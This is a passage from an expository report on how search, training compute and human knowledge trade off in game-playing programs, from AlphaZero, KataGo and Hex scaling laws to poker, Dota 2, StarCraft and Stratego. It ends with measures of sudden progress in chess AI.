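| Standard | Four TPUs compared with Stockfish's 44 cores |
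|---|---|
| Speed at neural-network arithmetic | About 45 times as powerful |
| Electrical power | About half |
| Chip area | Slightly smaller |
| Comparing and branching, which Stockfish needs | Almost none |

The first row uses Milos's estimate that four TPUs run networks as fast as 2,000 cores, which the programmer Richard Delorme confirmed in TalkChess' *AlphaZero beats AlphaGo Zero, Stockfish, and Elmo*. Delorme still thought the match fair, because a TPU uses 40 watts, compared with 145 for an ordinary processor, and takes up less than half the area. H. G. Muller, another chess programmer, argued in TalkChess' *AlphaGo and Stockfish played on similar hardware* that measuring both machines by neural-network arithmetic was bound to favour the one built for it. He wrote that the ordinary processor would look "infinitely more powerful" if they were measured by the operations Stockfish relies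 on.

Comparing the hardware by price doesn't settle the question either, because the estimates differ widely. DeepMind compared a first-generation TPU with the Titan V graphics card, which ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* rates as nearly identical to a $1,200 card. Four of those would cost $4,800, but Milos estimated that the equivalent of four TPUs would cost $24,000. He also proposed giving Stockfish custom evaluation chips, as Deep Blue had, which he thought would let it search 20 to 40 times as many positions.

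The result can reverse depending on how the hardware is compared. By power or chip area, Stockfish had no disadvantage and AlphaZero won fairly. By neural-network speed, an equal contest would give AlphaZero a forty-fifth of its time, and it had already fallen behind at a thirtieth. Giving Stockfish 45 times as many cores would be a different test, because its parallel search wastes much of the extra speed. AlphaZero's machine also had 44 ordinary cores, so on a stricter count it had everything Stockfish had plus four TPUs.

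Even if AlphaZero and Stockfish had played on equivalent hardware, the comparison would have left out the 45,000 TPU-hours that AlphaZero spent in training. Stockfish had no such training run and was instead developed through years of programmers' work and automatic testing. The match therefore compared two ways of preparing a program as well as two ways of searching. AlphaZero's preparation required hardly any human chess knowledge, but it used thousands of specialised chips for a working day.

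### Planning without the rules

AlphaZero still relied on the rules whenever it looked ahead. MuZero, DeepMind's next program, did without them there. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues described it in *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (2020). Three learned functions work together:

- The representation function turns the current position into a list of numbers, called a hidden state.
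- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a move and predicts the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network did.

During a search, MuZero applies the dynamics function repeatedly instead of moving pieces on a board. A hidden state need not resemble a real position, because training only requires that, several moves ahead, the predicted probabilities match what the search later chose and the predicted value matches the result of the game. MuZero can therefore ignore any detail of the board that does not affect those predictions. Its search also includes illegal moves until MuZero learns that they are useless.

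MuZero was still given some knowledge of the game, namely which moves were legal in the actual position and who had won at the end. Without this information, it could not have played a complete game or learned from one.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, with less computation per position. The same method learned dozens of Atari video games without being given their rules. Training for each board game used 1,000 TPUs to generate games and 16 to adjust the network. AlphaZero used five times as many chips for self-play, but they were from an earlier, slower generation, so we can't tell from the chip counts whether learning the rules took more computation than starting with them.

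## How far can knowledge, training and search stand in for one another?

AlphaZero reached top strength in Go without human games or handmade features, so training compute can replace at least some human knowledge. It is hard to tell from DeepMind's programs how much compute this takes, because DeepMind changed several things at once from one program to the next. Other researchers have since measured these trade-offs more directly, testing how much longer a program must train without a given piece of knowledge and how much less search it needs after longer training.

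### The price of Go knowledge

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so a team at Facebook rebuilt it for Go and published the result. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes a 16-day run in which 2,000 GPUs played about 20 million self-play games. An early version beat four leading professionals 20–0, taking 50 seconds per move while the professionals had no time limit.

The programmer David Wu then built KataGo, which also starts from random play and uses no human games. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) reports that KataGo passed ELF's final strength after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs of the same type. It used 1.4 GPU-years of computing, about one-fiftieth of ELF's 74. With equal numbers of simulations per move, KataGo scored 239 out of 400 against ELF, a lead of about 69 Elo points.

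Four of Wu's main changes would work in many games:

- AlphaZero's training needs many finished games to learn who is winning, but it needs long searches to learn good moves. KataGo searches deeply on a quarter of its moves and quickly on the rest, so it gets more games from the same compute.
- KataGo makes the search try some unlikely moves several times, then removes the wasted tries from the record that the network learns from.
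- "Global pooling" layers let the network use information from the whole board when it judges one area.
- The network also learns to predict the opponent's next move.

Two further changes are specific to Go. The network learns to predict the final score and who will own each point of the board, which helps it learn from a loss which parts of the board it misjudged. It also receives handmade inputs, some of which the original AlphaGo used, and follows two minor rules about passing.

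Wu measured the effect of each change by training KataGo without it for about two days. The last column shows how many times more training the reduced program needed to reach the same strength.

| Removed part | Type | Elo points lost | Extra training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed deep and quick searches | General | 87 | 1.37 times |
| Forced tries and cleaned records | General | 53 | 1.25 times |
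| Global pooling | General | 176 | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's move | General | 74 | 1.30 times |
| Predicting ownership and score | Go | 190 | 1.65 times |
| Handmade inputs and passing rules | Go | 161 | 1.55 times |

Together, the general changes reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 3.6, and the Go-specific ones by about 2.6. Measured in doublings, Go knowledge supplied 1.4 of the 3.2 saved, or 42 percent. But Wu regards predicting ownership as an example of a general idea, that a network learns faster if it also predicts the parts that make up a result. If we count it as a general method, the share of Go knowledge falls to 20 percent. This choice of classification affects the share more than any likely measurement error.

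The six factors multiply to 9.1, far short of 50. Wu suspects the changes help more in longer runs and attributes some of the remaining gap to differences in implementation. The tests also didn't isolate the effect of starting KataGo with a small, fast network and enlarging it three times. The 9.1 could also be too high, because testing each part of a finished program overstates the contribution of parts that reinforce one another.

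Extra training replaces some kinds of knowledge better than others. Like AlphaGo Zero, ELF learned ladders slowly, and it still made mistakes with them late in training, even when it searched 6,400 simulations per move instead of the usual 1,600. Tian and colleagues suspect that this kind of network is poorly suited to a pattern that can run across the whole board. A short program can work out a ladder exactly, so KataGo receives the answer as an input. Wu did not test this input separately, so we don't know how much training compute it saves.

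Better methods reduced the compute KataGo needed to reach a given strength, and its developers used the compute they saved to train a stronger program. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo needed 513 GPU-days to beat ELF, and its later networks had more than 15,000 GPU-days of training, about 29 times as much.

### Trading training for search

Hex allows a cleaner experiment because its board can be any size. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped grid, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. He saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and rated them from the results of 700 million games. MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, set the top of the rating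 scale.

On every board, strength stayed near random play at first, then rose in a straight line against the logarithm of training compute, and levelled off at perfect play. On the rising part, the best programs followed

Elo = 510 · log₁₀(training compute) − 430 · (board size) − 4,400.

Ten times as much training added about 500 points, or 150 per doubling. Adding one row and column to the board lowered playing strength by 430 points, and recovering them takes 10^(430/510), or about 7, times as much training. By this formula, perfect play on an 11 by 11 board would take about 49 times as much training as on a 9 by 9 one. Jones could not check this against perfect play, because MoHex does not play perfectly on larger boards.

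He then varied the number of positions that each program searched during play, from 1 to 512. On the 9 by 9 board, programs with ten times as much training needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well, down to a search of a single position.

Suppose a Hex program has trained for 3 GPU-hours, about what Jones needed for near-perfect play on the 9 by 9 board, and searches 512 positions per move, which takes one second. At this rate, with 30 GPU-hours of training it would play equally well by searching 512/15, or about 34, positions in 0.07 seconds. The time saved would make up for the extra 27 GPU-hours after about 104,000 moves, or roughly 3,500 games at 30 moves each. A second tenfold increase in training would cut the search to about 2 positions. But it would take another 270 GPU-hours and save only 0.06 seconds per move, so making up for the extra training would take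 nearly 16 million moves. A third increase could not cut the search fifteenfold again, because only about 2 positions would be left.

Extra search takes less computation than extra training to strengthen a program that will play only one match, but more for a program that will play millions of games. Jones had expected search to need much less computation than training. He explains the difference by the fact that search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve it in all of them.

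More search also made ELF much stronger. Tian and colleagues found that doubling its simulations added about 200 Elo points, far more than the 56 per doubling that AlphaGo gained from extra machines. The copy with twice as many simulations won 80 to 90 percent of its games as White but only 55 to 75 percent as Black, and its advantage as Black nearly disappeared at the highest simulation counts. White receives 7.5 bonus points for moving second, which probably explains some of the difference between the colors. ELF was also playing itself, which tends to exaggerate the gains.

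### Do the rates carry over to other games?

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, repeated the training experiment with two other games. In Connect Four, players drop pieces into a grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. In both games, a player's strength γ followed

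γ ∝ C^0.55,

where C is training compute and the rating is 400 · log₁₀(γ). Ten times as much training added 220 points, less than half of the gain in Hex. A program with twice the training of its opponent would score about 59 percent, compared with about 70 percent in Hex. Neumann and Gros do not know why the rates differ. The games may differ in kind, or the cause may be that Jones made his networks both wider and deeper while they changed only the width.

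They also found that, with enough training, playing strength grew as the number of network parameters to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. Together with the result for compute, this implies that the best network size grows as C^(0.55/0.88), where C is training compute, so ten times as much compute calls for a network about four times as large. By this rule, AlphaZero's networks were up to a hundred times too small for the compute DeepMind used to train them, though the rule may not apply to chess or Go.

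A larger network also takes longer to evaluate each position, so the program can examine fewer positions in the same time. When Neumann and Gros gave every Connect Four program the same compute per move, strength rose with network size at first, but the largest networks were weaker than that trend would suggest. AlphaGo's builders faced the same tradeoff and chose a less accurate but faster policy network for their matches.

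In other games, larger networks can even play worse. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained networks on checkers and on Oware, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds. Strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Other training settings produced stronger Oware players, so the programs had not reached perfect play. Neumann and Gros found that networks learn frequent positions best. In these two games, play converges on a small set of endings, so late positions that hardly affect the result are among the most common. The larger networks became better at those endings and worse at the early positions that decide the game.

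More search doesn't always make up for a weaker network either. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a chess program that scored 1,658 points when it played the network's first choice and 3,251 when it searched 100,000 times per move. The last tenfold increase in search added 137 points. A much smaller network, trained to copy the large one, reached 2,873 with 100,000 searches, about 240 points below the large network with 10,000 searches.

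### Chess without search

If training can replace most of a program's search, a large enough network might play chess well with none. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), first titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took 10 million games between people on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves and took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the scores. The program plays the legal move that the network scores highest.

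The program earned a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs it rated only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several causes for the gap:

- People resign lost games that programs play on.
- The two groups seldom play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale.
- Programs punish tactical mistakes more severely.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) likewise treats ratings from games between engines as a separate scale from the human ratings often quoted for such networks. The network also had a little help from search in reaching its rating of 2,895. When its top five moves all looked almost certain to win, Stockfish chose among them, because the network could otherwise play on without finishing the game.

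The ratings below come from a tournament that DeepMind ran among the programs.

| Program | Search during play | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's value network | None beyond each legal move | 1,992 |
| DeepMind's searchless network | None beyond each legal move | 2,299 |
| Leela Chess Zero's value network | None beyond each legal move | 2,418 |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2,470 |
| Stockfish 16, the teacher | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 |
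| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2,858 |

The network's strength comes from both learned knowledge and stored search. Stockfish produced the scores it learned from by searching before play, so those searches count as training compute under the classification used for Chinook's endgame tables. Unlike those tables, which covered only the positions they contained, the network can handle positions it has never seen. It solved 95 percent of a set of chess puzzles, although fewer than 2 percent of their starting positions were in its training data. It had learned something general about chess, but it still rated about 400 points below Stockfish.

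Some of the program's stored knowledge came from people. Its training positions came from human games, and Ruoss and colleagues note that Stockfish 16's evaluation network learned from an earlier version that used human chess heuristics. So it would be inaccurate to say that the program learned without search or without handcrafted knowledge.

The program also does not save computation during play, since it replaces a search over many positions with a large calculation for each legal move. Its builders call it impractically slow and expect that it would do badly in tournaments that limit compute.

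Leela's network, which learned from self-play, was stronger without search than the one that learned from Stockfish. Self-play also trains a network on the results of search, but those results improve as the network does. Stockfish's scores stay fixed, and Ruoss and colleagues think their method is unlikely to produce a program much stronger than the engine it learns from.

### Language models that plan

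DeepMind next added search back, using a network designed like its Gemini language models. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on moves scored by game engines in chess, Connect Four, Hex and Chess960, a form of chess with shuffled starting positions. The model reads a position as text and writes out the legal moves with their values. It can also write the position that follows a move, so in chess it can search without a separate program that knows the rules, somewhat as MuZero does.

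The model rated 2,923 in chess without search. Schultz and colleagues then let it guide a Monte Carlo tree search:

| Simulations per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2,923 |
| 100 | 2,988 |
| 500 | 3,131 |
| 2,000 | 3,209 |

Between 100 and 2,000 simulations, each doubling added about 51 rating points, close to the 55 measured for the frozen chess network in 2026. Schultz and colleagues warn that the ratings are not accurate for real play, because they anchored the scale to fast games, which the model would be too slow to play.

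A second version of the model searched without any outside program. The team trained it on written-out search trees up to three plies deep, with positions scored by Stockfish. Before choosing a move, the model wrote its own tree and applied minimax to it. Longer trees produced stronger play. The model had learned even the search procedure, but from examples that still depended on a conventional engine.

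These models share the design of language models but were trained only on games. Models that reason about chess in ordinary words were much weaker. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) states that, as of April 2026, its authors knew of none that had reached competition level that way. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that C1-4B, a model trained to reason its way through chess problems, drew 12 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and won none. The same paper tested ChessLFM, a small chess model, with and without its own search. Search added about 310 points at 30 times the time per move, or roughly 63 points per doubling. Two of the paper's own models, which learned from games and used no search, were still 50 to 70 points stronger than ChessLFM with its search. In that comparison, better training added more strength than five doublings of thinking time.

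### Where the rates stop applying

Each rate comes from particular programs tested over a limited range. Jones's straight line runs only from random play to perfect play, and it comes from small networks on small boards. Wu's ablations covered two days of a 19-day run. Applying the Hex rate to Connect Four would overestimate the rating points gained from extra training by more than a factor of two, and applying it to network size in Oware could get the direction of the effect wrong.

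The rates also depend on games having exact rules. A computer can play millions of games against itself using only computation, and the rules determine who won each one. It can also look ahead without error, because it knows which position follows each move. Training compute can replace human examples only because the rules provide unlimited correct results. Schultz and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work, which needed large amounts of game data and reliable engines to score it. They leave open how to build a value function for ordinary conversation, where no rule determines which reply is best.

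## Does the pattern hold in backgammon, poker and video games?

In chess, checkers, Go and Hex, both players see the whole position and nothing depends on chance. Dice, hidden cards and real-time play all make it harder to look ahead, so programs for games with these features test whether search, training and human knowledge can still replace one another.

### Backgammon with and without handmade features

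Backgammon players move their checkers according to the roll of two dice. There are 21 different rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so looking one turn further ahead multiplies the number of positions by about 400, compared with 35 in chess. Gerald Tesauro of IBM concluded that even the fastest supercomputers could not search far enough ahead to help much, so a backgammon program had to judge positions well instead.

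Tesauro's first strong program, Neurogammon, was a neural network that learned from records of expert games. Its inputs included the number of checkers on each point of the board and handmade features for ideas such as the strength of a blockade. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes its successor, which learned by self-play. After each move, TD-Gammon compared its new estimate of the result, Y(t+1), with the previous one, Y(t), and changed its weights w by

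Δw = α · (Y(t+1) − Y(t)) · Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k).

The sum runs over all positions k so far in the game, and ∇Y(k) is the change in the weights that would raise the estimate for position k. The constant α sets the step size, and λ sets how far back the correction reaches. If the program's estimate of its winning chances rose from 60 to 70 percent from one move to the next, it raised its estimates for the earlier positions. At the end of the game, the actual result replaced the final estimate.

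Tesauro tried self-play with and without the handmade features. Together with his networks trained on expert games, this nearly fills a two-by-two table.

| | Learned from expert games | Learned by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | Weaker than the self-taught network | Strong intermediate, about equal to Neurogammon |
| Board and handmade features | Neurogammon: strong intermediate | TD-Gammon: close to the best humans |

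The self-taught network that saw only the board matched Neurogammon, so self-play made up for the loss of both the expert games and the handmade features. Tesauro had reported earlier that self-taught networks also beat comparable ones trained on a very large set of expert games. But the handmade features still added a great deal, and with them TD-Gammon far surpassed every previous backgammon program.

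In AlphaGo, by contrast, handmade inputs raised move-prediction accuracy by only about one percentage point. The size of the networks probably explains much of the difference. Tesauro's best board-only network had 40 hidden units and trained on 200,000 games, and he found that larger networks and longer training helped substantially. A much larger network might have learned most of the features itself. Matthews (2006) trained networks on backgammon and three other dice games and again got stronger players by adding derived features to the raw board.

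The dice also helped the program learn. They led it into a wide variety of positions, whereas a program that plays itself at chess or checkers can keep repeating a narrow range of games. They also ensured that even random games eventually finished, so the network always had a result to learn from. Backgammon therefore suited self-play unusually well. AlphaZero's builders had to add random noise to get some of the same variety.

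TD-Gammon's later versions also looked one ply further. For each possible move, the program considered every roll the opponent might make and the opponent's best play with that roll. It is hard to tell how much this helped, because version 2.0 gained the extra ply and much more training at the same time. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players, version 2.0 lost 7 over 38, and version 2.1 lost 1 over 40. The average loss fell from 0.25 points a game to 0.03, but that change could easily be luck. Even if the standard deviation is only two points a game, the difference of 0.23 has a standard error of about 0.4.

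Expert analysis gives better evidence that the program improved. Bill Robertie, a former world champion, estimated that version 1.0 would lose 0.2 to 0.25 points a game to the best humans and that version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of them. Together, more training and the extra ply were worth about 0.2 points a game. Tesauro expected a third ply to remove many of the remaining endgame errors, but it would have taken about 400 times as much computation, or nearly nine doublings.

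### Why hidden cards break ordinary look-ahead

Unlike a chess program, a poker program cannot evaluate a position without knowing how it would have played in other positions, because the value of a bet depends on what the opponent infers from it. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100, either with the best possible hand or as a bluff. The opponent must pay $100 for a chance to win $200, so calling breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. If the player never bluffs, the opponent should always fold, but then the player should always bluff.

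Minimax picks one best move in each situation, so it cannot work out how often a poker program should bet with each hand it might hold. The program has to balance those choices against one another. It aims for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In two-player poker, a program that plays an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

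Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon built Libratus, which beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, and Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. Both programs computed a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, called a blueprint, by playing against themselves. To make this feasible, Brown and Sandholm grouped similar hands and limited bet sizes. During play, the programs computed better strategies for the situations that arose.

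| | Libratus | Pluribus |
|---|---|---|
| Players at the table | 2 | 6 |
| Preparation | About 15 million core-hours over two months | 12,400 core-hours over eight days |
| Computer during play | 1,400 cores | 28 cores |

Pluribus needed about 1,200 times less computation to prepare than Libratus and 50 times fewer cores to play, although it faced more opponents. *Let's Read*, a forum post that quotes the Pluribus paper, puts the cost of the blueprint at $144 in cloud computing. At the same price per core-hour, Libratus' preparation would have cost about $174,000.

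The main algorithmic change from Libratus to Pluribus was how far the program looked ahead. From the third betting round on, Libratus worked out the rest of the hand. Pluribus stopped after a few moves, so it needed a new way to evaluate the positions where it stopped. A fixed score would assume that everyone continues in one particular way, and a plan that did well on that assumption might fail once an opponent adapted. According to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Pluribus let each player choose among four ways of continuing: the blueprint, and versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. A plan that bluffed too much would then do badly, because the simulated opponents could call more.

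The shorter search accounts for only part of the reduction. The supplement to *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* by Brown and Sandholm (2019) summarises several technical innovations in Pluribus. Libratus and Pluribus also played different games. Libratus may also have used far more computation than it needed, because its builders wanted to be sure of winning and had no reason to look for the minimum.

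We have better evidence on how much search during play helped. In test matches against an earlier champion poker program, Libratus roughly broke even when it used its blueprint alone but won clearly when it also searched. Brown said in a 2024 talk that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds helped as much as making its model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. That figure is probably extrapolated from how slowly the blueprint improved with size, so it is stronger evidence for the limits of blueprints than for the power of search in general.

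### What OpenAI's builders wrote into a Dota 2 program

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight for about 45 minutes to destroy each other's base. OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019. It learned by playing against itself, without using human games, but its developers had simplified the problem in several ways.

Scripts decided the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities, which items they kept in reserve, and how the team used its courier, a unit that carries items. The program also received shaped rewards, which are small rewards for progress before the game ends, such as collecting gold, gaining experience and destroying buildings. It lost points when its heroes died. Without this feedback, it would have had to learn from a single win or loss after about 20,000 actions. The matches also used restricted rules. Teams chose from 17 heroes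 instead of 117 and could not buy items that let a player control several units at once.

OpenAI repeatedly changed the program and the game's rules during the ten-month main run. To avoid starting again each time, the team used a method it called surgery to carry the trained network over to the new version. It then trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch on the final setup. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that Rerun took about 20 percent of the main run's resources and won more than 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. That is a lead of about 680 Elo points, although matches between such closely related programs exaggerate differences.

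A team that knew the final design in advance could therefore have saved at least 80 percent of the computation. But OpenAI worked out the design during the main run, so the extra computation is better understood as part of the research than as waste. Rerun does not show what the scripts and shaped rewards contributed, because it used them too.

### Human games in StarCraft

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which players build an economy and an army while seeing only part of the map. In 2019 it reached a rating above 99.8 percent of active human players. Like AlphaGo, it began by learning to imitate people, using about 971,000 recorded games. After this imitation stage alone, it was better than 84 percent of players.

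DeepMind then trained AlphaStar in a league of agents. The main agents tried to beat every opponent, while exploiter agents looked only for weaknesses in their opponents. This prevented the main agents from forgetting how to beat one style of play as they learned to beat another. DeepMind trained twelve agents for 44 days on 32 TPUs each, about 17,000 TPU-days in total.

In DeepMind's ablations of AlphaStar, agents that learned without any human data were very weak, the opposite of what happened in Go. This is probably because a player who starts at random almost never builds a working economy and army, so self-play produces few useful examples. Adding exploiters to the league made the main agents stronger, as did several specialised parts of the network. The ablations used smaller training runs than the final system, so self-play alone might still have worked with much more computation.

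Later work on a simpler game suggests that some of these aids are less necessary than they seemed. In Generals.io, players spread armies across a grid and try to capture the opposing general, again without seeing the whole map. An earlier agent from the same project learned first from human games. According to a conference version of their work, Straka and Schmid then dropped imitation, shaped rewards and training against a population of agents, and rewarded the program only for winning.

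In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report that their program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18 after seven days of training on four GPUs. Those scores correspond to leads of about 180 and 100 Elo points. In ablations of the training method, using a running average of the network's recent parameters consistently made the program stronger, and learning only from the most informative moves halved the computation needed for each round of training.

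A fast simulator made this possible. It produces more than 40 million frames a second on one GPU, and Charles University's *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* describes a 10,000-fold speed-up and 260 billion steps of training. At full speed, the simulator could generate that many steps in about two hours, so nearly all the computation could go into the network. StarCraft is too complicated to simulate as quickly, while Generals.io takes about a minute to learn, so the result does not show that AlphaStar could have succeeded without human games.

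### Stratego, first without search and then with it

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A player sees where the opposing pieces stand but learns a piece's rank only when it fights. A poker program can consider every hand an opponent might hold, because Texas hold'em has only about a thousand possible pairs of cards, whereas Stratego has about 10⁶⁶ possible starting arrangements.

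DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego program, used no search. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained it from scratch by self-play, using a method designed to approach a Nash equilibrium. In games with hidden information, ordinary self-play can cycle between strategies without settling on one. In matching pennies, for example, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Each player keeps adapting to the other's latest habit, and neither settles on the correct strategy of choosing at random.

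DeepNash avoids this by penalising a player for moving away from a reference strategy. For a player's own move a, the reward becomes

r′ = r − η · log(π(a)/π₀(a)),

where r is the normal reward, π(a) is the probability of the move, π₀(a) is its probability under the reference strategy, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The opponent's penalty counts in the player's favour. Learning now settles at a stable point, which becomes the next reference strategy. In Perolat and colleagues' example of matching pennies, the first reference chose heads 99.9 percent of the time. The players settled at 89.6 and 26.3 percent, and repeating the process brought both towards 50.

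DeepNash still had some human help. Its network's inputs included deductions a careful player would make, such as which ranks each piece could still have after the moves so far. After training, people added rules to filter out very unlikely moves and clear mistakes. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the online platform Gravon and placed third in its rankings.

Its successor, Ataraxos, combined self-play with search. In a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, it won 15 games, drew four and lost one. That score of 85 percent corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points, with a plausible range of roughly 170 to 600. The margin may understate its strength. According to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the program played a fixed strategy, so Niemeijer could look for weaknesses over the whole series.

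According to InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026), Ataraxos has a second neural network that estimates what the hidden pieces are from how they have moved. The program generates plausible arrangements, plays out its candidate moves in each, and chooses a move based on the results. It does not have to go through every possible arrangement, which the poker programs' methods would require.

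Training was also much cheaper. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at a few thousand dollars, whereas earlier efforts in the field had cost millions. Ataraxos used 16 GPUs for a week and four more for four days to train the second network, or 128 GPU-days. It played 163 million games against itself, and DeepNash played about 34 times as many. That ratio matches Perolat and colleagues' settings of 7.21 million training steps with 768 games each, or about 5.5 billion games.

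Playing fewer games explains only part of the saving. If DeepNash cost at least $1 million, playing 34 times fewer games at the same price per game would still have cost about $29,000. Each game must therefore also have been at least three times cheaper, and the team wrote a simulator that plays millions of moves a second on GPUs. Better learning also helped. Their program made large changes to its strategy early in training and smaller ones later, which was meant to keep it from cycling through the same strategies.

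It is less clear how much of Ataraxos' strength came from search during play, because the learning method changed too. Search was probably important, since the builders trained a separate network to make it possible. The methods are more general than those of the poker programs. *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) reports that the system beat top human players in other strategy games with different rules.

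### Where human knowledge remained

| Program | Main computation | Handcrafted parts | Human game data | Best test of separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | Up to about 1.5 million self-play games | Features of the position | No | Networks with and without features |
| Libratus | 15 million core-hours, then 1,400 cores in play | Groups of similar hands, limited bets | No | Matches with and without search |
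| Pluribus | 12,400 core-hours, then 28 cores in play | Groups of similar hands, limited bets | No | Comparison with Libratus |
| OpenAI Five | Ten months of training, the largest run here | Scripts, shaped rewards, restricted rules | No | Rerun, for the final design only |
| AlphaStar | About 17,000 TPU-days | Specialised network | Yes | Ablations of human data, league and network |
| DeepNash | 5.5 billion self-play games | Deductions about hidden pieces, filter for mistakes | No | Comparison with Ataraxos |
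| Ataraxos | 128 GPU-days | Second network for hidden pieces | No | Comparison with DeepNash |
| Generals.io agent | 28 GPU-days | None in the rewards | No | Ablations of the training method |

Self-play replaced records of human play in most of these games, as it did in Go, and only AlphaStar still needed them. Handcrafted knowledge lasted longer, but its role changed. Tesauro's features gave his program knowledge of what good play looks like, as Deep Blue's evaluation rules did. In most of the later programs, people instead used their knowledge to make the problem smaller, by grouping poker hands, scripting purchases in Dota 2 or working out which ranks a Stratego piece could still have.

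Such simplifications are harder to classify as knowledge or algorithm than an evaluation rule is, and they can matter more. A program that can choose from only 17 heroes plays a different game, and we can infer little from its training compute about how much the full game would have required. OpenAI Five's matches are therefore poor evidence that computing power alone is enough to master Dota 2 as people play it.

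## Were the milestones sudden jumps, and did extra hardware cause them?

Deep Blue and AlphaGo both won their matches years earlier than some experts had expected. A surprising victory can mean that a program leapt far ahead of its predecessors, or that programs had been improving steadily and reached the champion's level that year. Telling these apart requires a way to measure how sudden an advance was. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, has applied such a measure to dozens of technological trends.

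### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier rate of progress it came. In an example from its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years. The group calls a jump substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred.

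Whether a milestone counts as a sudden jump depends on the trend line, which researchers choose by judgement. They decide whether past progress was linear or exponential and in which year the current trend began. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the growth in tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships from 1637 to 1876 shows eleven substantial jumps when compared with a linear or exponential trend, but none when compared with a hyperbola, a curve that steepens faster than an exponential.

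AI Impacts found at least one substantial jump in 20 of the 38 trends it examined, but it had looked for cases that seemed sudden, so the share among all trends is probably lower. Only two of its 21 case studies concern AI, one on chess and one on AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Neither contains a substantial jump, though the group had only two earlier years of results to compare with AlexNet's.

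### The chess record

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the best program on the Swedish rating list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The ratings rise in a nearly straight line, with no jump equal to ten or more years of progress. The largest jump, equal to four years of progress, came in 2008, when the list's organisers introduced faster computers and Rybka 3 at the same time. The group's *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* dates the jump to 2007 and puts it at a bit over five years. The group copied the ratings from Wikipedia without checking them.

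Ratings near the top of the scale also leave little room for a ten-year jump. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the best program's rating rose from 2,902 in 2006 to 3,558 in July 2020, or about 47 points a year. A ten-year jump within a single year would require ten years of progress on top of the usual one, or about 517 points. Regan calculated that the largest possible lead over an engine able to draw one game in ten is 510 points. Late in the list's history, even a perfect new program might therefore not have registered as a substantial jump.

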